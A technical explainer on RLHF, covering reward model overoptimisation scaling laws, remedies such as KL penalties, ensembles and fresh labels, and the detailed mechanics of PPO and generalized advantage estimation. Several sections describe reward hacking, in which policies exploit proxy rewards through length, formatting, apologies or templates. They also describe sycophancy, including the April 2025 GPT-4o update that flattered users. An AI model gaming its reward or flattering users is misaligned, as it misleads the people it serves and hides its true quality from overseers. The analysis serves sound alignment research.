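They optimised in two ways: PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs, and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. In both cases they measured how far the responses had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The divergence is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 responses costs 5.9 nats. These curves fitted the gold scores:

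$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The starting policy scores zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly they turn into losses (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient). Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

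Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ in the reinforcement learning curve. These values are only for illustration.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 196 | 14 | −0.78 |

The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$, which reaches zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Here $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, and the peak height is $\beta d \approx 1.79$. Stopping at 9 nats instead of at the peak, about 20 nats, would lose only 6% of the possible gain. Continuing to 148 nats would eliminate the gain entirely, while the proxy score, which rose roughly in proportion to $d$ in the experiments, would be higher than ever. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where its height is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$.

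Larger proxy reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on their size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect. In the example, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

The number of comparisons also mattered, but its effect was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement over one pass, whereas a single pass over 8,000 did much better. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

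These curves are averages over many prompts, and results on a single prompt can be less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 samples. Among 100, its top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model makes errors too, so these experiments measure only how far a proxy departs from its labels. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, they don't measure any difference between the labels and what people want.

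### Later tests of the scaling laws

Quality can rise and then fall even without PPO or a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes, and says it can begin before a run has gone through its data once.

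Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

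where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot select very strongly. The second applies because comparisons carry information only about the responses they include. If $pM$ is 100, the second limit is about 3.3 standard deviations, and a hundred times as many comparisons raise it only to about 4.5.

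They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the data support slow logarithmic growth more strongly than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, but that noise had no consistent direction, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of biased labellers. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and nobody has yet checked the law by training a policy.

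Larger policies may also be more fragile than the results for the two sizes in the 2022 experiment suggested. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies against their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest were still near their best after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, although peaks measured in steps can't be compared directly with peaks measured in KL divergence. With judges that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher scores.

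### Length, formatting and agreement

The features that reward models overrate are usually ones that went along with quality in the labelled data but are easy to produce without it. Length is the best-documented example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, relied more heavily on length. The paper also reports that adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. When one overrated feature is no longer rewarded, the policy can still exploit others.

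*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If the better answers in the labelled data tended to have headings and bullet points, a policy can raise its score by adding them to an answer with no substance. Anthropic's early crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, which would have taught a reward model to reward the appearance of a citation. Policies can also reuse a template. In one of Raychev and colleagues' most successful runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line, and the judge that served as the standard still rated them highly.

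*Sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is harder to correct because people like being agreed with. A model might praise a poor plan or confirm a mistaken belief. A labeller who holds the same mistaken belief will mark the agreeable answer as better, so a reward model that predicts the labels accurately will score the wrong answer higher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

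On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, covering matters such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memories of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together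 they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an "early assessment", and its account includes no measurement that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

OpenAI mostly repeated the same mistake in its checks before the release. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases.

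More clicks of the same kind would have strengthened GPT‑4o's bias rather than corrected it, because users' approval probably measured what they liked at that moment quite well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. The gold-model experiments could not have revealed this failure, because their labels are right by definition.

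### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is the usual defence against this shift. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths with PPO. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

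A tight limit also restricts how much the policy can improve. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the corresponding coefficient in online DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak rating from their gold judge rose from under 400 Elo points to over 1,100, so the stronger settings had stopped the policy well short of the rating it could reach. The formula of Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, or by about 2.3 nats for ten times the data. That rule does not transfer directly to PPO, which uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

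KL divergence also measures only how far the policy has moved, regardless of direction. A small change that exploits one weakness of the reward model may barely increase it. Keeping the policy close to its starting point does not guarantee reliable scores either. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), DPO policies trained with a tighter constraint produced responses closer to the reward model's training data, but the reward model's uncertainty about them rose. The paper links this to the low diversity of the responses.

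### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, since they may not all overrate the same response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied this with a gold model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that they worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when only the fine-tuning differed. However, ensembles did not remove flaws that all their members shared.

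Averaging reward models cannot remove an error they all share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance 1 and a part of its own, also with variance 1. A single model's error then has variance 2. Averaging five models reduces this to $1 + 1/5 = 1.2$, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.01, but no number of models can bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble with a common bias grows, the trained policy converges on the one that suits the biased average reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that a shared error is harmless if it raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, since their ranking stays the same. If all the models overrate long answers, however, the ranking can change, and the policy can exploit the error. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence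 that the score is right, although disagreement is a useful warning sign.

### Fresh labels on the current policy's responses

Collecting new comparisons on what the policy currently writes addresses the shift directly. Gao and colleagues applied their formula to a run of total distance $d$ divided into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model trained for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final score would be $\beta d \ln k$ higher than with a single reward model. In the worked example, four stages would raise the peak from 1.8 to 4.3. Each extra stage adds less than the one before, since the second adds 0.69 to $\ln k$, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29.

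In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with PPO, using a 410-million-parameter policy and labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive beyond that point, even when each reward model trained only on the newest labels and so had no more data than the first. In that case, the improvement must come largely from which responses were labelled, which is clear evidence that distribution shift is a separate problem from scarce data.

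Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, as expected, since it also gave the reward model more data. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the original supervised model was the most reliable choice, while a policy that continued from an overoptimised version of itself usually failed to recover. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds added little over using the latest one, although ensembles did better when the reward models grew from 70 to 160 million parameters. All of these models are tiny by current standards. Because the labels came from a model, the study does not show whether repeated human labelling would correct a bias that the labellers share.

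New human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead proposes using the policy's hidden states to update the reward model during training. This may help the reward model adapt as the policy's outputs change, but hidden states contain no new information about what people prefer.

### Larger and cleaner preference sets

For most developers, the obvious remedies are more labels and a larger reward model, and the gold-model experiments showed that both help. Increasing the reward model's size still helps when it is already larger than the policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 Elo points with an immediate-answer judge of the same size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one, on a scale shared by all their runs.

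Adding labels has quickly diminishing returns, as the logarithm in Aouad and colleagues' law implies. Cleaning the data can help more than adding to it, as the Skywork team's unchecked pairs showed, and it can remove biases that extra labels would only reinforce. But even a perfectly clean dataset covers only the responses in it.

### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy

Most of these remedies aim to make the reward model more accurate, but training also requires its scores to be far enough apart. Razin and colleagues call the spread of a reward model's scores over one policy's responses to a prompt the *reward variance*. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward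 variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer.

To test the idea, they compressed the scores of the reward model they treated as ground truth, without changing their order. This produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. They used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a method that has no critic, and compared it with the learned reward models, whose accuracy on the policy's responses was between 59% and 66%. The perfectly accurate model raised true quality much more slowly than the learned ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned model even worked better than training on the true reward. The advantage was temporary, because with longer training the learned models levelled off sooner and could start to make the policy worse.

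The best reward model also depends on the policy, because scores that are well spread for one policy may be bunched for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, no reward model was best for all of them. The least accurate one had the highest score variance for every policy, and training with it raised its scores the most, but true quality did not rise with them. The dependence on the policy may partly explain why Malik and colleagues saw high-scoring reward models fail with policies from a different line of base models.

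A judge can become less useful for training a policy even as its accuracy improves. Raychev and colleagues saved versions of a reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3% accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared rankings of reward models on three tests of personal preferences with their rankings after PPO. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

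However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, of many possible measures, accuracy and similar fine-grained ones best predicted results after RLHF, with an overall correlation of 0.77. Experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest how both findings can hold. Across six reward models, variance alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one pass through the data, while accuracy alone had a negative correlation. An average of the two had a correlation of 0.94.

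## How PPO uses the critic to guide the policy

A reward model scores a whole response, but the policy chooses one token at a time. PPO has to convert the score into a separate adjustment for each token, and the critic's predictions largely determine how much credit each token gets.

In one example, a four-token response ends in a correct answer and earns a reward of 1, with no KL penalty. The critic predicts a final reward of 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after the first token, 0.3 after the second and 0.8 after the third. The second token looks like a mistake and the third like a recovery, though the critic could also be wrong.

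### The policy gradient

The quantity to maximise is the average reward of the policy's responses, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]$, where $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters. The reward can't be differentiated through the sampled text, because a small change in the parameters changes the probabilities of tokens and not the tokens themselves. The policy gradient differentiates the probabilities instead:

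$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The third expands the log-probability of a response into the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The result is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy.

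For each sampled token, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The update moves in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. All four tokens in the example get a weight of 1, including any mistakes, while a response with a reward of 0 would change nothing. The update is still correct on average, because a harmful token gets a weight of 1 less often than the alternatives do. Over enough responses, the alternatives become more likely relative to it.

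### Why raw rewards are noisy

"Enough responses" can be a very large number. Suppose that the policy has two plausible choices for the second token and picks each half the time. The one it picked in the example leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, and the other one 50% of the time. Let $z$ be the difference between their logits, the raw numbers that the network turns into probabilities. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is +0.5 when the policy picks the first token and −0.5 when it picks the second. The average update to $z$ is therefore

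$$0.5\times0.7\times0.5 \;-\; 0.5\times0.5\times0.5 = 0.05$$

which correctly favours the first token. But any single response gives +0.5, −0.5 or 0, and the standard deviation of these updates is 0.38, nearly eight times the average.

The noise can be far worse with a reward model, because the overall level of its scores is arbitrary. If the two possible rewards were 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1, the average update would still be 0.05, but the standard deviation would be 5.3. An equally reliable estimate would take about 190 times as many responses.

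Longer responses add to the problem. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out that the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of earlier and later actions. In a 500-token response, the reward for any one token also reflects the other 499 choices.

### Subtracting a baseline

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, so that the weight on each token is $R - b(s_t)$. This leaves the expected update unchanged as long as $b$ depends only on the prefix. To see why, fix a prefix $s$ and average the baseline's contribution over the next token:

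$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so a weight that is the same for every token has no effect on average. This is also why PPO can leave out KL penalties on earlier tokens when it weights a later one. Those penalties depend only on the prefix, so they are a baseline too.

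In the two-token choice, the true value of the prefix is 0.6, the average of 70% and 50%. Subtracting this value from the reward cuts the standard deviation of the gradient estimate from 0.38 to 0.24, which reduces the number of responses needed by a factor of 2.6. With rewards of 10 and 11, subtracting a baseline of 10.6 again gives a standard deviation of 0.24, but reduces the number of responses needed by a factor of about 490.

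The baseline does not have to be accurate. If the critic predicted 0.2 instead of 0.6, the average update would still be 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The critic would have to be wrong by more than 0.6 to do worse than no baseline.

The proof relies on two conditions. One is that the baseline does not depend on the token it is applied to or on anything that follows from it. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) notes that a baseline may use outside information such as a reference answer, but not later tokens or the response's own reward.

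The other condition is that the update must differentiate the log-probabilities of the same policy that sampled the tokens. Large training runs often break this condition slightly, because one program generates the responses and another computes the updates. The two may round numbers differently, or the first may be using parameters that are a few updates old. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) shows that the average in the proof is then no longer zero, so the update contains a "drift" term that pulls the policy towards the program that generated the text. An exact value function would cancel the drift on average, but an imperfect critic leaves some in proportion to its error at each prefix. The effect may be small when the two programs nearly agree. When Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with mild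 rounding in the sampling program, an uncorrected policy gradient stayed stable for 800 steps. Training became less stable as they made the rounding coarser.

### The critic network

The critic, like the reward model, is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. If $h_t$ is the network's hidden state at the end of prefix $s_t$, the prediction is

$$V_\phi(s_t) = w\cdot h_t + c$$

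where $w$ is a list of learned weights, $c$ is a learned constant, and $\phi$ stands for all the critic's parameters. PPO reads the reward model's output only at the end of the response, but it reads the critic's output at every position. Each prediction depends only on the prefix, as the baseline proof requires.

Current software still follows this design. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training library, describes a critic with an architecture and tokenizer compatible with the policy's. With a shared tokenizer, the critic splits the text into the same tokens as the policy and makes one prediction for each.

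### Temporal-difference errors

A baseline makes the updates less noisy, but the outcome of the whole response still determines every token's weight. The critic can also supply evidence about individual tokens, because its prediction changes as the response grows. The *temporal-difference error* of a token is the reward at that token plus the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

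Nothing remains to be earned after the last token, so the value there is 0. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model trained this way, uses the same convention. In the example the errors are:

- First token: $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$
- Second token: $0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$
- Third token: $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$
- Fourth token: $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$

If the critic is exact, each of these errors is the true advantage of its token, and using it as the weight in the policy gradient removes all the noise that later tokens would add. An inaccurate critic makes the weights inaccurate too.

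### Generalized advantage estimation

An estimate of a token's advantage can cover more tokens before relying on the critic. For the first token in the example, the change in prediction over one token is 0.1. Over two tokens it is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, and over three it is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. Over the whole response, the observed reward replaces the final prediction, which gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The first three estimates *bootstrap*, meaning they use one of the critic's later predictions in place of the outcome.

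*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed in their 2015 paper, takes a weighted average of all these estimates. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the weights. The one-token estimate gets $1-\lambda$, the two-token estimate gets $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, and so on, with the remaining weight going to the estimate that uses the observed outcome. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the weights for the first token are about 5%, 4.8%, 4.5% and 85.7%, and the average is 0.44. The sum simplifies to

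$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

which a program can compute backwards from the last token with the rule $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Temporal-difference error | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
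| Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the reward minus the prediction just before the token. All four advantages are positive, so PPO makes all four tokens more likely. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantages equal the temporal-difference errors, and PPO makes the second token less likely even though the response succeeded. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantages are close to those for $\lambda = 1$ because the response is short. The weight on the observed outcome shrinks by 5% with each additional token before the end of the response, so long responses need a different $\lambda$.

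Lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise because it gives less weight to what happened long after the token. If 100 tokens remain, and their temporal-difference errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the variance of the advantage is 100 times that of a single error with $\lambda = 1$, but only about 10 times with $\lambda = 0.95$.

The usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ comes from older work on games and simulated robots. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, a simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99, while $\lambda = 0$ gave poor results. They also used a discount factor slightly below 1, which biases the update even when the critic is perfect, whereas a $\lambda$ below 1 biases it only when the critic is wrong. Language-model training normally has no discount, so $\lambda$ is the only one of the two settings to choose.

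### One iteration of PPO

PPO repeats the following steps, usually hundreds or thousands of times:

1. Sample responses from the current policy, and record the probability it gave to each token. These recorded probabilities belong to the "old" policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. NVIDIA's example configuration samples 16 responses to each of 32 prompts.
2. Score each finished response with the reward model or an automatic check.
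3. Give each token a reward of $r_t = -\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$, which is its share of the KL penalty, and add the score to the reward of the last token.
4. Run the critic over each response to get a prediction for every prefix.
5. Compute the temporal-difference errors, and then the GAE advantages, working backwards from the last token.
6. Update the critic by reducing the squared error between its predictions and their targets.
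7. Update the policy with the clipped objective described below, often in several passes over the same responses.
8. Discard the responses and start again with the new policy.

Step 3 lets PPO apply a token's KL penalty only to the advantages of that token and earlier ones. With $\lambda = 1$, a penalty of 0.03 on the third token in the example would lower the advantages of the first three tokens by 0.03. The fourth token's advantage would stay the same because the policy had already incurred the penalty before choosing that token.

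Many implementations also rescale the advantages after step 5, subtracting their average over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates stable when the scale of the rewards changes.

### The probability ratio and the clip

Generating responses is expensive, so PPO tries to get more than one update out of each batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the *probability ratio*

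$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

and maximises the average of $\rho_t\hat{A}_t$. A token that is now 1.1 times as likely as when the old policy sampled it counts 1.1 times as much. At the first update the ratio is 1 and the gradient of $\rho_t\hat{A}_t$ is $\hat{A}_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, the ordinary policy gradient. The correction covers only the choice of token and ignores changes in how often the policy reaches the prefix, so it is reliable only while the old and new policies are similar.

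Without some restraint, repeated updates on the same batch would keep raising the probability of every token with a positive advantage, on the strength of one noisy sample. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, therefore clipped the ratio:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

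The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of the range. A common choice for $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

Suppose the old policy gave the third token in the example a probability of 0.20. Its advantage with $\lambda = 0.95$ is 0.69, so the objective rises as the token becomes more likely, until its probability reaches 0.24 and the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat, so this token no longer contributes to the update. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective is flat once the ratio falls below 0.8.

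Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If updates for other tokens lowered the third token's probability to 0.15, its ratio would be 0.75. With clipping alone, the objective would be flat at that ratio, so the token's advantage could not raise its probability again. The minimum selects the unclipped term, $0.75\times0.69$, which keeps the gradient nonzero.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clipped objective with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Objectives that instead penalized KL divergence from the old policy averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. Without a clip or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. The policies were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the size of the effect may be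 quite different in language models.

The clip has no effect in some language-model runs. Lambert points out that many developers make only one update per batch, so the ratio is still 1 when they compute the gradient. Tülu 3 used four passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. NVIDIA's example uses four passes and clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28. The higher upper limit gives the policy more room to reinforce tokens it rarely picks.

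Clipping discourages large policy changes but does not strictly prevent them. Once a token's probability ratio reaches the clip limit, its own loss term stops pushing it further, but updates for other tokens can still carry it past the limit because all tokens share the same parameters. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for another training library, advises developers to check that the average ratio stays near 1, and describes an average of 2 or 0.1 as a sign that the updates are too drastic.

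The clip restrains how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, and that version changes with each new batch, whereas the KL penalty restrains how far the policy moves from the frozen reference model throughout training. A policy can therefore stay within the clipping range at every iteration and still end up far from the reference model.

### Updating the critic

The critic learns from the same responses. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives the target that many implementations use, which is the old prediction plus the estimated advantage:

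$$\hat{V}_t = V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_t) + \hat{A}_t, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{V}_t\big)^2\Big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, every target in the example is 1, the response's reward. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.04, so the prediction of 0.3 gets the largest correction. Responses that fail pull the predictions for their prefixes towards 0. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of its targets, so if 70% of responses from some prefix succeed, the best prediction for that prefix is 0.7. In practice the policy rarely writes the same long prefix twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones.

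With $\lambda = 0$, the targets are 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 1, so each prediction moves towards the next one. The prediction after the first token would fall from 0.6 towards 0.3, even though the response succeeded. The reward directly affects only the last prediction, and it takes many updates to influence the predictions for earlier prefixes. PPO can use one $\lambda$ for the critic's targets and another for the policy's advantages.

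Some implementations also clip the critic's update. NVIDIA's loss takes the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for the same prediction limited to within 0.2 of the old one. If the old prediction is 0.3 and the target is 1, the loss stops pushing the prediction up once it reaches 0.5, and further correction can only happen in the next batch.

PPO must compute the advantages before it updates the critic. If the critic trained on the example first and learned to predict 1 at every prefix, all four temporal-difference errors would be 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the response. Schulman and colleagues gave this argument in 2015 for using the old critic's predictions. NVIDIA's library trains the critic before the policy but avoids the problem by keeping the advantages it computed at the start of the iteration.

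### Baseline error and bootstrap error

The advantage calculation uses the critic's predictions in two places, and errors have different effects in each. In the two-token choice described earlier, the policy succeeds 70% of the time after picking the second token, so the critic's prediction of 0.3 at that point is too low by 0.4. We assume its other predictions are right, including 0.5 for the alternative token.

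With $\lambda = 1$, this error affects only the third token's advantage. The critic's prediction of 0.3 is the baseline for that token, so the advantage is 0.7, whereas a correct critic would give 0.3. But any other token the policy might pick at that position also gets an advantage 0.4 too high, whether the response succeeds or fails. By the baseline proof, the effects of this excess on the policy gradient cancel on average and only add noise. The second token's advantage is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, which doesn't depend on the mistaken prediction.

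With $\lambda = 0$, the same prediction also stands in for the outcome of the second token. That token gets an advantage of −0.3 instead of +0.1, while the alternative gets $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$. The average update to the logit difference is now

$$0.5\times(-0.3)\times0.5 \;-\; 0.5\times(-0.1)\times0.5 = -0.05$$

The correct update was +0.05, so the policy moves away from the better token as fast as it should move towards it. Sampling more responses doesn't help, because the critic always makes the same prediction for the same prefix. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the average update is 0.045, which has the right sign and is 10% too small.

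If the critic had been right, bootstrapping would have helped. Suppose only 30% of responses really succeed after the second token. The token's true advantage is then −0.3, and $\lambda = 0$ gives exactly that from a single response. With $\lambda = 1$, the token gets +0.4 when the response succeeds and −0.6 when it fails. These estimates also average −0.3, but only over many responses, and the estimate from the successful response in the example has the wrong sign.

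The two effects can be separated for any response. Let $e(s)$ be the critic's error at prefix $s$, its prediction minus the true value. The GAE advantage then equals the one a perfect critic would give, plus

$$-\,e(s_t) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\big[e(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, e(s_{t+2}) + \lambda^2 e(s_{t+3}) + \dots\big]$$

The first term is the *baseline error*. It depends only on the prefix, so it adds noise but no bias. The rest is the *bootstrap error*, which depends on the token the policy sampled and the tokens after it. It is zero if $\lambda = 1$ or if the critic's values for the later prefixes are correct. It also adds no bias if its average is the same for every token the policy could have sampled.

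Analyses of the critic's influence don't always distinguish between these. *SeeUPO* (2026) bounds the error in the advantage by the critic's largest error multiplied by $(1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount, this multiplier falls from $1+\gamma$ at $\lambda = 0$ to 1 as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The remaining 1 is the baseline error, which does not bias the policy. Without a discount, the multiplier is 2 for every $\lambda$ below 1, so the bound is no reason to prefer $\lambda = 0.95$ to $\lambda = 0$. The formula covers responses of unlimited length, in which almost all the weight eventually falls on the critic's predictions. In the four-token example, only 14% of the first token's weight falls on them when $\lambda = 0.95$.

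*Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) does separate the two errors for an estimate that looks a fixed number of tokens ahead. It argues that looking further ahead reduces the bias because the discount shrinks the bootstrapped prediction. This argument also fails without a discount, because looking further ahead then reduces the bias only if the critic's later predictions are more accurate or the estimate reaches the actual outcome.

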